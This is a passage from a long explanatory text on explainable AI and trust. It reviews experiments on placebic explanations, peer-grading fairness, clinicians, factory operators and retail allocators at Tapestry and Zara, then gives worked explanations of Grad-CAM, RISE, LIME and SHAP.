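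Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect with an app that seemed to recommend meals. Thirty people used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten participants got no explanations. Ten got real ones that described how the app calculated its advice and how certain it was, and ten got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm".

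| Out of ten people | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they felt they understood how it reached its results | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The empty explanations seem to have made people feel that they understood the app, so it may be hard in practice to separate reassurance from the feeling of understanding. The explanations also changed some people's choices. The four who chose the salad after an empty explanation said they had put the algorithm's recommendation ahead of the mother's tastes.

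With ten people per group, these results are only suggestive. If the empty explanations had no effect, a difference as large as 0 against 4 would occur about 9% of the time. One of those explanations was not quite empty, since it promised that the user would "reach the best result" with the recommendation, and that promise may account for some of the effect.

*Beyond Satisfaction*, a larger study by Shymanski and colleagues, supports part of the finding. In it, 189 people chose the ages at which imaginary Americans should claim Social Security, the public pension, to get the largest total payout. They got useful explanations, empty ones or none during ten practice scenarios, then took a test without help. People found the useful and empty explanations equally satisfying, but those who had received useful ones made smaller errors than those who had received empty ones. Satisfaction is different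 from trust, but a developer who asked users only how they liked the explanations would have missed the difference in errors.

Other research suggests this reassurance may have limits. The same paper mentions a study by Bingjie Liu in which empty explanations raised trust when people thought the explanations came from a human, but not when they thought they came from a machine. Langer and colleagues also proposed that people examine a reason more carefully when something prompts them to. People at the copier were less willing to accept a poor excuse when the inconvenience was bigger. An empty explanation might therefore be enough for a choice of lunch but not for a decision to stop a production line.

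### Fairness and control

People affected by a decision may care whether the procedure was fair, even if they dislike the result. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 learners in an online course who marked each other's essays. An algorithm adjusted the marks to correct for graders who were unusually harsh, generous or inaccurate. Every learner saw their final grade. Some also read a short description of the adjustment, and others read the description and saw each grader's original mark and how the algorithm had changed it.

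The learners then answered four questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and whether they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted learners as disappointed if their grade was more than two points below the one they had given themselves.

| What the learner saw | Trust when the grade was about as expected | Trust when the grade was disappointing |
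|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, procedure and individual marks | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Disappointed learners had more trust when they saw a description of the procedure, but less again when they also saw the individual marks. Kizilcec suggests that the marks were confusing or drew attention away from the fair procedure and back to the bad grade. Similarly, users in the dating-site experiment seemed to need an explanation mainly when the results were unexpected.

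The description closed the gap between satisfied and disappointed learners partly because trust was higher among the disappointed and partly because it was about half a point lower among the satisfied, although Kizilcec found no reliable effect of transparency in the satisfied group. The study was small, and its significance tests compared satisfied with disappointed learners at each level of information, not disappointed learners across levels. A larger study is therefore needed to confirm the dip in trust among disappointed learners at the highest level.

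It is also hard to know which level of trust was right. The description was relevant because earlier work had found that such adjustments make peer grades more accurate. But every learner read the same description, including those whose grades were wrong. The individual marks could have helped a learner spot a bad grade, such as when one grader's mark was far below the rest. Some of the loss of trust may therefore have been justified.

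In *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, Langer and Valera (2024) propose that people affected by a decision mainly need reasons they can act on. For example, a learner disappointed with an AI's grade on an essay might get more from knowing which part to improve than from an explanation of the statistics behind the grade.

Feeling fairly treated can also depend little on the quality of the decision. In *From Opacity to Transparency*, a study of AI-scored job interviews, transparency brought interviewees' stress closer to what they felt with a human evaluator. The people evaluating them relied on the AI's scores, which did not distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones.

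A long explanation may slightly weaken people's feeling of being in charge when they make decisions with an AI's help. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) gave 557 students, mostly in business, the same AI recommendations on matters such as hiring and budgets. Half also saw six to eight reasons for each recommendation. These students rated their autonomy, meaning how much they would feel the decision was their own, at 3.73 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the others.

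The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the decisions were imaginary. The two groups did not differ detectably in how confident or capable they felt about working with AI. Margondai and colleagues did not measure trust, so their study gives little reason to think that lost autonomy makes people trust an AI less. Lost autonomy could instead make people more willing to go along with the AI, if they feel it has already done the thinking.

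### When an explanation lowers trust

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies of doctors and other clinicians. Five found that explanations raised trust, two found that they could either raise or lower it, two found no effect, and one was inconclusive. Clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations tended to raise trust, while complex or contradictory ones could lower it.

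The evidence is thin because every study had at least a moderate risk of bias and several were very small, including one with two physicians. In the largest, 295 physicians said they were more inclined to trust and use AI whose results they found easier to understand, but this only shows their stated preference and doesn't test the effect of explanations.

Two of the studies, by Naiseh and colleagues, show how clinicians can fail to check an AI's recommendations. Some skipped the explanations because they seemed long, redundant or irrelevant. Others misunderstood them, or looked at them only to confirm what they already thought. Clinicians were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them find incorrect recommendations.

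In a study by Gaube and colleagues, doctors' trust and accuracy also responded differently to annotations on X-rays. The annotations had little or no effect on trust, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, but emergency and internal medicine doctors made more accurate diagnoses with them. Radiologists did not benefit detectably. An explanation may help most when a user knows enough to check a finding but might not have noticed it alone.

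People can be right to lose trust in a program when an explanation shows that it had a bad reason for its decision. Suppose a program correctly predicts that a machine will fail, but the explanation shows that it relied mostly on the day of the week. The engineer should trust the program less, even though it was right this time, because it will probably go wrong when the factory changes its schedule. Participants in Chan's loan experiment also lost trust when they learned that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk score.

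Judging a model by its explanations only works if the explanations are faithful and the user is right about what counts as a good reason. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of how accurate it was. A model can be reliable for reasons that people do not recognise, and a poor explanation method can make a good model seem unreliable.

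### Which responses can calibrate trust

An explanation can help users decide which answers to trust only if it tends to look worse to them when the AI is wrong. Suppose again that an AI gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. This time two users, an expert and a novice, read the AI's reason for each answer, accept the answer if the reason looks sound, and reject it otherwise. The expert is good at recognizing reasons that support wrong answers, but the novice finds 90% of reasons convincing, whether the answer is right or wrong.

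| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a reason that looks sound | 72 | 72 |
| Right answers with a reason that looks bad | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong answers with a reason that looks sound | 8 | 18 |
| Wrong answers with a reason that looks bad | 12 | 2 |
| AI's accuracy when the reason looks sound | 90% | 80% |
| AI's accuracy when the reason looks bad | 40% | 80% |
| Correct final decisions | 84 | 74 |

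The expert should trust the AI much more when its reason looks sound, and scores higher than the AI alone by doing so. A convincing reason gives the novice no evidence that the answer is right, because the AI is right 80% of the time whether or not the novice finds its reason convincing. The novice would score higher by ignoring the reasons and accepting every answer.

Of these responses, only checking can give a user the expert's results. A diagram of the process, an empty sentence or a description of a fair procedure is the same for every case, so it can narrow the acceptance gap without helping anyone find a mistake. Accurate information about a procedure can still help people choose between systems, such as a grading scheme that corrects for harsh graders and one that does not.

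The mere presence of an explanation doesn't show that a system is good, because developers of bad systems can provide one too. A sentence that explains nothing is easy to write, and GPT-4V produced plausible reasons for wrong diagnoses as well as right ones.

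## The black-box problem in factories and supply chains

People who run factories and stock shops have the expertise needed to check an AI's reasons. They know their machines and products, and they usually find out before long whether a decision was good. Many of them still make little use of the AI their employers provide. According to ITEA, a European research programme, workers in process industries such as paper and chemicals rarely trust AI, either because it is unexplained or because it doesn't fit what experienced staff know.

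Operators may reject an AI's advice because they don't understand it or because it contradicts their experience, and these two causes need different remedies. An operator who doesn't understand the advice might accept it after seeing the reasons. But if the advice contradicts twenty years of experience, seeing the reasons may only convince them that the AI is wrong.

### Too many readings to take in by eye

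ITEA's EXPLAIN project ran from 2022 to 2025 and built explanations for AI in settings such as mines, power stations, paper mills and electronics plants. Its guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, describes plants that run day and night while sensors record temperatures, pressures and flows every few seconds or faster. A plant with 500 sensors that each take a reading every five seconds would collect 8.6 million readings a day. A single reading means little without earlier readings and those from neighbouring sensors.

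Mistakes are expensive because plants are hard to stop and slow to respond. In a pulp mill, a large vessel called a digester cooks wood chips to remove lignin, the substance that holds the fibres together. Operators track the remaining lignin with a measure called the Kappa value. A change to a setting may take several hours to show an effect, so an operator who follows bad advice can spoil hours of pulp before noticing.

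For *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues (2025) observed and interviewed ten control room operators at two Swedish mills. When the Kappa value drifted from its target, typically about 30, the operators plotted related measurements on one graph and looked back up to eight hours for a cause. If they found none, they searched the past weeks, months or even a year for a similar episode to see what had worked then.

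When a model forecasts that Kappa will reach 34, these operators know to expect a problem but not which setting to change. Even an operator who trusts the forecast completely may be unable to use it. Opacity can therefore be a practical obstacle in a factory even when operators trust the model. The experiments on apartment prices and speed dating could not show this.

Zhang and colleagues built a prototype that listed the most influential measurements and found five past episodes in which Kappa had stayed between 27 and 32. Five operators tried it and liked having both kinds of explanation, but they struggled to tell how closely the old episodes resembled the current one.

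### Operators, engineers and model builders

People in the same plant need different explanations. A model developer wants to know whether the model has learned a false shortcut from the data. A process engineer can judge whether the model's reasoning makes physical sense. The operator on shift needs to know why the alarm went off and where to send someone. *On the Importance of User Role-Tailored Explanations in Industry 5.0* argues that explanation methods currently serve AI experts rather than process engineers or operators.

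Operators think about causes, but the usual lists of influential measurements often reflect correlations. Suppose a model relies on a flow reading that tends to rise when the wood chips are wet. The reading may predict bad pulp well, but turning down the flow won't make the chips any drier.

The EXPLAIN Project tested a fault-detection dashboard with power station operators in Germany. The operators rated the list of influential measurements as the most helpful feature, because it could guide a colleague to the fault. They also liked being able to compare a signal with how it should have looked, which they otherwise had to do by hand. They wanted the AI to raise alerts but leave the decisions to them.

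According to the EXPLAIN Project, explanations significantly improve the chance that a plant will adopt AI. Its evaluations are weak evidence for this because they mostly recorded what people thought of prototypes. The guidebook also notes that mature AI is not yet widespread in industry, so little is known about what operators do with explanations over months of ordinary work.

### Bleaching advice that operators ignored

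In *Explainable AI for the Process Industry*, Fikret describes a pulp and paper mill where operators made little use of a system's recommendations on bleaching chemicals. Most had many years of experience and a gut feeling about the best action, and they found it hard to trust a system that did not always agree with them. This is a designer's short account and gives no usage figures, but it suggests that the operators objected mainly to the advice itself.

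In *Designing for Uncertainty in AI*, Ljungberg and Kjellberg (2026) interviewed operators at the Braviken paper mill in Sweden before the mill had adopted an AI system. When unsure, the operators relied heavily on experience and fixed rules. To trust an AI, they wanted to see the reasons for its predictions and its past accuracy. The paper cites earlier research in which operators found automation helpful while a process was stable but often trusted it less during disturbances, when they struggled to tell whether it was working properly.

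If operators reject advice because they think they know better, the mill needs to find out whether they do. It would have to compare the pulp quality and chemical costs of similar batches when operators followed the advice and when they did not, because a chart of the reasons behind the advice can't show whose judgment was better.

### Two stock models at Tapestry

At Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade, allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment on how these allocators used two models that performed about equally well.

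Half of the recommendations came from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, and the other half from a machine-learning model that used sixteen weeks of sales and other information, such as promotions and holidays. Brown reports that both models gave recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgements.

An allocator can easily check the simple model's predictions. Suppose a store sold 10, 12 and then 20 handbags in three weeks, and the model gives these weeks weights of 20%, 30% and 50%. It predicts sales of 2 + 3.6 + 10 = 15.6 bags. The allocator can see that the last week contributes most of the total, decide that its 20 sales were a fluke and send only 12 bags. The machine-learning model doesn't give them a calculation they can check this way.

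Allocators accepted the machine-learning model's recommendations more often and made better decisions with it. When they overruled the simple model, stores ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and earned less. Brown gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees, including ten of the allocators who made these decisions. When the simple model recommended something surprising, allocators often made up a story about how its inputs had led to that result, then used the story to justify overruling the model. DeStefano and colleagues use the term "overconfident troubleshooting" for cases where people reject an interpretable model's advice because they overestimate how well they understand a complex process. This resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, except that here the false confidence led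 people to reject advice.

The allocators also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model. When they could not judge a recommendation themselves, they could rely on the judgement of these colleagues, who knew the job as well as they did.

### Was opacity the reason?

The experiment shows that experienced staff will follow an opaque model, and even prefer it to a simple one. But the two models differed in several ways besides opacity, so hiding the simple model's formula would not necessarily have made staff follow it more.

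One difference was the information the models used. An allocator who knew that a holiday was coming had a good reason to adjust a three-week average, but less reason to adjust a model that already accounted for holidays. Two models that perform equally well overall can also make mistakes in different cases, and the simple model's mistakes may have been easier to anticipate. Still, the allocators' changes made results worse on the whole, so they can't have been good at telling which recommendations needed correcting.

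The models also differed in age. *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company was replacing the average with the machine-learning model at the time. Allocators may have been in the habit of overruling the old system, or may have taken its replacement as a sign that it was poor.

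Peer involvement is another possible cause, and DeStefano and colleagues attribute the result to its combination with opacity. A separate experiment gives some support for the role of peers. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an editorial in *Management Science*, describes how Greiner and colleagues asked people to estimate Airbnb prices. Participants followed an algorithm's advice more when the researchers presented it as incorporating human expertise.

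To separate these causes, a company could give all its allocators the same model, show the formula to half of them, and tell an independently chosen half that colleagues had tested the model.

### The same algorithm, explained in different ways

Altintas and colleagues ran an online experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of an explanation. Participants managed an imaginary bread shop and ordered loaves each day before they knew the demand. In this kind of problem, the best order usually differs from the best guess of demand. If a loaf costs $1, sells for $4 and is worthless the next day, the shop loses $1 on each unsold loaf and misses $3 of profit on each loaf it is short. The manager should therefore order enough to meet demand on 3 / (3 + 1) = 75% of days. If demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 950 loaves, the best order is 725, although average demand is 500.

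An order of 725 loaves would leave bread unsold on about three days out of four. Good advice can therefore look wasteful on most days, with its benefit visible only in the total profit.

The analysis covered 609 people, 516 of whom had help from an AI. In each of 30 rounds, those 516 chose an order, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided which of the two to use. Some faced steady demand, ranging from 450 to 550 loaves, and the others faced erratic demand, ranging from 50 to 950. The table shows how often they followed the AI and how much they said they trusted it afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 7.

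| What people saw besides the recommendation | Followed AI, steady demand | Followed AI, erratic demand | Trust, steady demand | Trust, erratic demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General information only | 40.1% | 50.1% | 4.74 | 3.49 |
| Why the AI recommends what it does | 41.7% | 50.8% | 4.81 | 3.63 |
| How it calculates the order, step by step | 29.9% | 46.1% | 4.33 | 3.51 |
| Both explanations | 33.5% | 37.8% | 4.88 | 3.78 |
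| The AI's total profit beside their own | 41.2% | 54.8% | 5.23 | 4.48 |

People who saw how the AI worked followed it about 7 percentage points less than those who saw only general information, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.074). The drop was about 9 points for people who saw both explanations, with stronger evidence of a real difference (p = 0.015). Because all the groups used the same algorithm, differences in data or peer involvement can't explain this result, although they might explain the one at Tapestry.

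Altintas and colleagues think people who understood the steps believed they could calculate a better order themselves. But only 8.5% of participants earned more than the AI. If people had always followed its advice, they would have earned about 3% more on average when demand was steady and 27% more when it was erratic.

Participants' comments plausibly reflect this overconfidence, but the experiment did not measure it directly. Altintas and colleagues suggest that it is strongest when demand is steady. Results from the group that saw only the calculation fit this suggestion, but the group that saw both explanations showed the opposite pattern.

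The result also differs from the apartment experiments, where, in the cleanest comparisons, people who could see the formula followed it at least as closely as people who could not. This is possibly because the bread shop managers made the same kind of decision dozens of times, so they had more chance to develop their own theory of how to order. If so, explanations may backfire more in routine work than in one-off decisions.

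People facing erratic demand followed the AI more than people with steady demand did, by about 10 points, but trusted it one point less. They may have doubted themselves even more than they doubted the AI. The gap in following the AI shrank by about one percentage point per round and had closed by about the thirtieth round. Altintas and colleagues suspect that people judged the AI by how closely it matched each day's demand instead of by its profit over time.

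### Clearance prices at Zara

Managers at the fashion retailer Zara often rejected a pricing system's recommendations for reasons that seem to have had little to do with how it worked. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied the system, which recommended weekly price cuts during clearance sales, in *Believing in Analytics* (2023). It had raised clearance revenue by 5.8% in a 2008 trial. Managers earned more when their revenue rose, so Zara expected them to follow its advice willingly. But in the winter 2010 sales, managers responsible for Zara's own stores followed only 61% of the recommendations, and managers of franchises only 46%.

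Managers often cut prices that the system had recommended leaving alone. Before the system arrived, they had cut prices whenever stock seemed unlikely to sell out by the end of the sales, and many apparently went on doing so. Suppose a store could sell 70 of its 100 coats at €60, or all 100 at €40. The higher price earns €4,200 and the lower one €4,000, but a manager used to aiming for empty shelves will see the 30 unsold coats as a failure.

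The figures fit this account. For each extra week that a group of products would take to sell out, managers of Zara's own stores were 0.9 percentage points more likely to depart from the recommendation, and franchise managers were 1.0 points more likely. If opacity had been the main problem, managers would have had little reason to reject the system more when stock was selling slowly.

Workload also affected whether managers followed the advice. They had hundreds of prices to set each week, and their old practice was to merge price groups to reduce the number of decisions. Each additional price group made managers of Zara's own stores 2.6 points more likely to depart from the advice, but franchise managers 1.5 points less likely. Apparently, some busy managers fall back on a familiar rule, while others let the computer decide.

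Zara then changed the screen twice. In 2011 it began to show managers their clearance revenue as a percentage of what the initial stock would have earned at full price, which had no detectable effect. In 2012 it added the manager's own figure for the same week a year earlier, and franchise managers' adherence rose by about 9.5 points relative to other managers'.

The second change made the goal easier to interpret, but not the algorithm, although Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca call it an improvement in interpretability. The estimate is also uncertain because Zara changed every manager's screen at once, including those of the comparison group, which had helped to design the new screen. The franchise managers who had followed the system least improved by 15 points, while those who had followed it most fell by 5. This is partly what one would expect if unusually high and low figures move back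 towards the average.

### Showing people the record

If experienced workers reject an AI because they think they know better, a record of results may raise their trust more than an explanation would, as outcome feedback did in the speed-dating experiments. In the bread experiment, reported trust was 0.7 points higher among people who saw the AI's total profit beside their own than among those who saw only general information, after adjusting for initial trust and the type of demand.

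But they followed the AI only 3 points more, a difference too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.44). Altintas and colleagues also recruited this group in September 2022, four months after the others, so the comparison was not fully randomised. The display seems to have improved people's opinion of the AI without changing their behaviour much.

Showing people their own record may matter more. The *Management Science* editorial describes an online experiment by Dargnies and colleagues with 754 managers who could let an algorithm make hiring decisions. When the managers received feedback on how well they hired, the share who handed the decision to the algorithm rose from 34% to 50%. This fits the idea that overconfidence was keeping managers from using the algorithm. The successful change at Zara also gave managers a way to judge their own performance.

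None of these studies is a field experiment in which a company randomly chose which workers saw an algorithm's track record. The laboratory evidence is a good reason to run one, particularly in factories, where operators say they want this record and managers often already collect the data for it.

### When overruling the AI is right

The allocators at Tapestry lost sales by overruling a model, but human changes can also help. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment by Kesavan and colleagues at an American car-parts chain. Letting people adjust the forecasts used by the stock algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average. The items that benefited most included those with high margins or little sales history.

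An algorithm has little data to learn from when a product is new, so a person's knowledge is more useful then. But people can find it hard to tell when they know something the algorithm doesn't. Balakrishnan and colleagues, whose work the editorial also describes, found that people tend to mix their own forecast with the algorithm's in fixed proportions. They therefore follow the algorithm too closely when they know something useful and not closely enough when they don't. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced this mistake.

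A list of the model's inputs explains much less than a step-by-step account of the calculation. An allocator who knows that the model ignores holidays can correct for a holiday and leave other recommendations alone. The list also gives them less to use in explaining away last week's sales as a fluke, so it may avoid some of the overconfidence seen at Tapestry, though nobody has tested this there.

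### What EU law asks

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for high-risk AI, which can include industrial systems that affect safety. According to the EXPLAIN Project's summary, Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and Article 14 requires that people can oversee the systems effectively while they are in use. These duties take effect on different dates for different types of system, so plant operators have to check which dates apply to theirs.

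These articles concern what people can do with the output, so a chart that operators misread would be a poor way to meet them. In the project's own tests, some users had trouble understanding the bands that showed a forecast's uncertainty. A program that decides how many handbags to send to a store probably would not count as high-risk, but a company may still want its staff to be able to catch the program's mistakes.

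### Finding the real obstacle

Opacity is most clearly the obstacle when workers would act on the AI's output but don't know how. When an alarm doesn't locate the fault, the operator has to search for hours, and an explanation can shorten that search. Opacity is also an obstacle when workers know something important and can't tell whether the model's output accounts for it.

Before it pays for explanations, a company can check its own records for other reasons staff overrule the AI. If they overrule a simple model as often as a complex one, explaining the complex one will probably not help much. If their changes nearly all go in one direction, as the price cuts at Zara did, they may be following an old rule or pursuing a different goal. If they overrule the AI more on busy days, the workload may be the problem.

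A conflict between an algorithm's advice and workers' experience is harder to diagnose, because the workers may be right. The *Management Science* editorial describes a field study by Liu and colleagues in which ride-hailing drivers were less likely to follow an algorithm's advice on where to go when it contradicted their own experience or what other drivers were doing. A driver may know that a street is closed, or may just remember one lucky evening in some area. To find out whether the drivers are right, the company has to compare what they earn when they follow the advice with what they earn when they ignore it, at similar times and places.

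## How heatmaps, charts and written summaries are made

A factory that finds opacity is the main obstacle still has to choose an explanation tool. Heatmaps suit photos, charts suit sensor readings, and a language model can describe a chart in sentences. These post hoc explanations all leave something out, and each can mislead in a different way.

### Grad-CAM heatmaps

Many networks that classify photos are convolutional. They slide small pattern detectors across the image and record on a grid, or feature map, how strongly each pattern appears in each place. In the last convolutional layer, the patterns can be as complex as parts of objects, but the maps still show where they occur. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) builds a heatmap from these maps.

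An engineer gives the trained network a photo and picks the output to explain, such as "scratched". Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for "scratched" would change if each cell of each map became slightly stronger. It averages these effects over all the cells of a map, which gives the map a single weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the score, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells. Grad-CAM then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU operation):

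heatmap = ReLU(Σ αₖ Aₖ)

Suppose there are only two maps. One responds to thin dark lines and has a weight of 0.5, and the other responds to smooth reflections and has a weight of −0.2. In the bottom left cell their values are 4 and 0, so the result is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 0 = 2. In the bottom right cell their values are 1 and 5, so the result is 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.5, which Grad-CAM replaces with zero. The software stretches the grid to the size of the photo and colours the bottom left corner red.

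Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because those cells probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the heatmap sometimes spread beyond the chosen object. But discarding these values means an inspector never sees the evidence against a scratch.

The location is also coarse. In one of the networks they used, the last maps had 14 × 14 cells. On a photo 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide, which could hold both a hairline scratch and the reflection beside it. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) made heatmaps for networks that find defect patterns on silicon wafers, and one network's final grid had only four cells.

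Even a sharp heatmap shows only which part of an image led to a network's decision, not why. Selvaraju and colleagues give the example of a photo that a network labels "tiger cat". Grad-CAM's heatmap highlights the cat but doesn't show why the network chose that kind of cat. They therefore multiplied the heatmap by the output of Guided Backpropagation, a method that produces fine detail, and the combined picture (Guided Grad-CAM) showed the stripes and pointed ears. Later tests found that this picture barely depended on what the network had learned, even though it looks more informative than the heatmap alone.

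### Covering parts of the image

Grad-CAM needs access to the inside of the network, which a vendor may refuse. An engineer without that access can cover part of the photo and see how the score changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this by moving a grey square across the image. Suppose the score for "scratched" is 0.90 for the whole photo, 0.88 with the square over the top edge and 0.20 with it over the bottom left corner. The bottom left corner then gets the strongest colour in the heatmap.

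A single square can miss evidence that occurs twice. If a part has two scratches, covering one may leave the score high because the other is still visible, and then neither looks important. *RISE* (2018) uses a large number of random masks instead, each of which hides many areas at once. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives the formula for the importance of pixel i:

aᵢ = E[f(x ⊙ M) × Mᵢ] / E[Mᵢ]

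The mask M is 1 where the photo x is visible and 0 where it is hidden, f is the network's score, and E is the average over all masks. So a pixel's importance is the network's average score when that pixel is visible.

These methods need many runs of the network for each photo, while Grad-CAM needs one run forward and part of one backward. *Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* (2025), a review of 75 industrial and medical studies, found that methods like Grad-CAM were fast enough for nearly real-time inspection but coarse, whereas methods that alter the input gave more detail but took more computing time and were less robust.

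It is also hard to remove something from a photo without adding something else. A grey square on polished steel may itself look like a defect, and a network may give the photo an odd score only because it has never processed one like it. The same problem arises when researchers test whether heatmaps are faithful.

### LIME: a simple model of one prediction

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates a black-box model with a simple formula that only has to be accurate near one case. The charts for individual couples in the speed-dating experiments came from LIME.

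For a program that sorts messages by topic, LIME takes one message and makes thousands of copies with random words removed. It runs the program on each copy and records the score. Copies that are closer to the original count for more, according to the weight

πₓ(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the copy z and the original x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. If σ is 0.5, a copy at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.37 and a copy at distance 1 has a weight of only 0.02. LIME then looks for the formula g that makes this sum as small as possible:

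L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

L is the formula's squared error in imitating the program f, with each copy weighted by closeness. z′ records which words the copy kept. Ω is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues made infinite for any formula with more than a set number of words. Each word in the formula gets one number, and the user sees these numbers in a bar chart. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of removing words.

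In one of their examples, a program that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism was right 94% of the time on test data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program would probably fail on messages from anywhere else, a problem that couldn't be detected from the accuracy figure alone.

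LIME can explain a prediction only in terms of the pieces it removes. If a model labels sepia photos "retro", it is responding to a tint that covers the whole picture, so no patch will account for the label. LIME's formula, which adds up separate contributions, may also imitate the model poorly if the model's behaviour changes sharply even for inputs close to the one being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the software can measure how well the formula fits and report this to the user. That seems worth doing because a bar chart looks the same whether the fit is good or bad.

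The bars can also change from one run to the next, because LIME draws its copies at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users should not overlook this uncertainty. More copies make the result steadier but take longer. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a model of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining an image network's prediction took about ten minutes.

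### SHAP: dividing a prediction among its inputs

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, object that LIME's weights and penalty are rules of thumb. They propose SHAP, which uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's prediction and a baseline, which is the prediction expected when none of the inputs are known.

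Suppose a model's baseline estimate of a machine's risk of failure is 10%. Adding only a high vibration reading raises the estimate to 30%, adding only a high temperature reading raises it to 20%, and adding both raises it to 60%. How much each reading contributes depends on which is added first, so SHAP averages each reading's contribution over the possible orders.

| Order | Vibration adds | Temperature adds |
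|---|---|---|
| Vibration first | 20 points (10% to 30%) | 30 points (30% to 60%) |
| Temperature first | 40 points (20% to 60%) | 10 points (10% to 20%) |
| Average | 30 points | 20 points |

Vibration gets 30 points and temperature 20, which add up to the rise of 50. For any number of inputs, the SHAP value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs, this share is always 1/2, as in the table. The second bracket is how much the prediction v changes when the model is given input i as well as the inputs in S.

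Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only way to divide a prediction among the inputs that meets three conditions. The values must add up to the prediction, a missing input must get a value of zero, and an input's value must not fall if the model changes but relies on that input as much as before or more. The calculation is long because 20 inputs have more than a million subsets. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) gives a shortcut for models made of decision trees. It can explain predictions by models with thousands of trees in a fraction of a second. For other models, the software usually estimates the values from samples.

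Cooling the machine would lower the model's forecast by 30 points, from 60% to 30%, because the model predicts 30% when only vibration is high. An engineer could easily expect a fall of only 20 points, to 40%, because the chart attributes 20 points to temperature. The two high readings together add 20 points beyond their separate effects, and SHAP splits these equally between them, so the user can't see that they interact. The real risk may not fall as the forecast does, since the model may rely on a correlation that isn't causal.

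### Inputs that move together

The worked example assumes that the model can make a prediction using the vibration but not the temperature. Real models usually need a value for every input, so the software has to fill in values for the inputs it treats as unknown. There are two common ways to do this.

The software can draw the missing value at random from other records. In the machine data described earlier, speed and torque usually move in opposite directions, so this produces machines with high speed and high torque, which rarely exist. The explanation then depends partly on the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs. The software can instead draw only values that fit the known inputs. But because torque reveals a lot about speed, torque then gets credit even if the model ignores it. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives the simplest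 case, a model whose output is just its first input. The second input still gets a nonzero value if it is correlated with the first.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way, but some of their approximations assume that the inputs are independent, which amounts to the first. Both ways can be useful. An engineer who wants to know what happens if a sensor breaks needs to know which inputs the model uses, while one looking for signs of trouble may care more about which readings carry information. If a chart isn't labelled with the method used, they have to guess which of these it shows.

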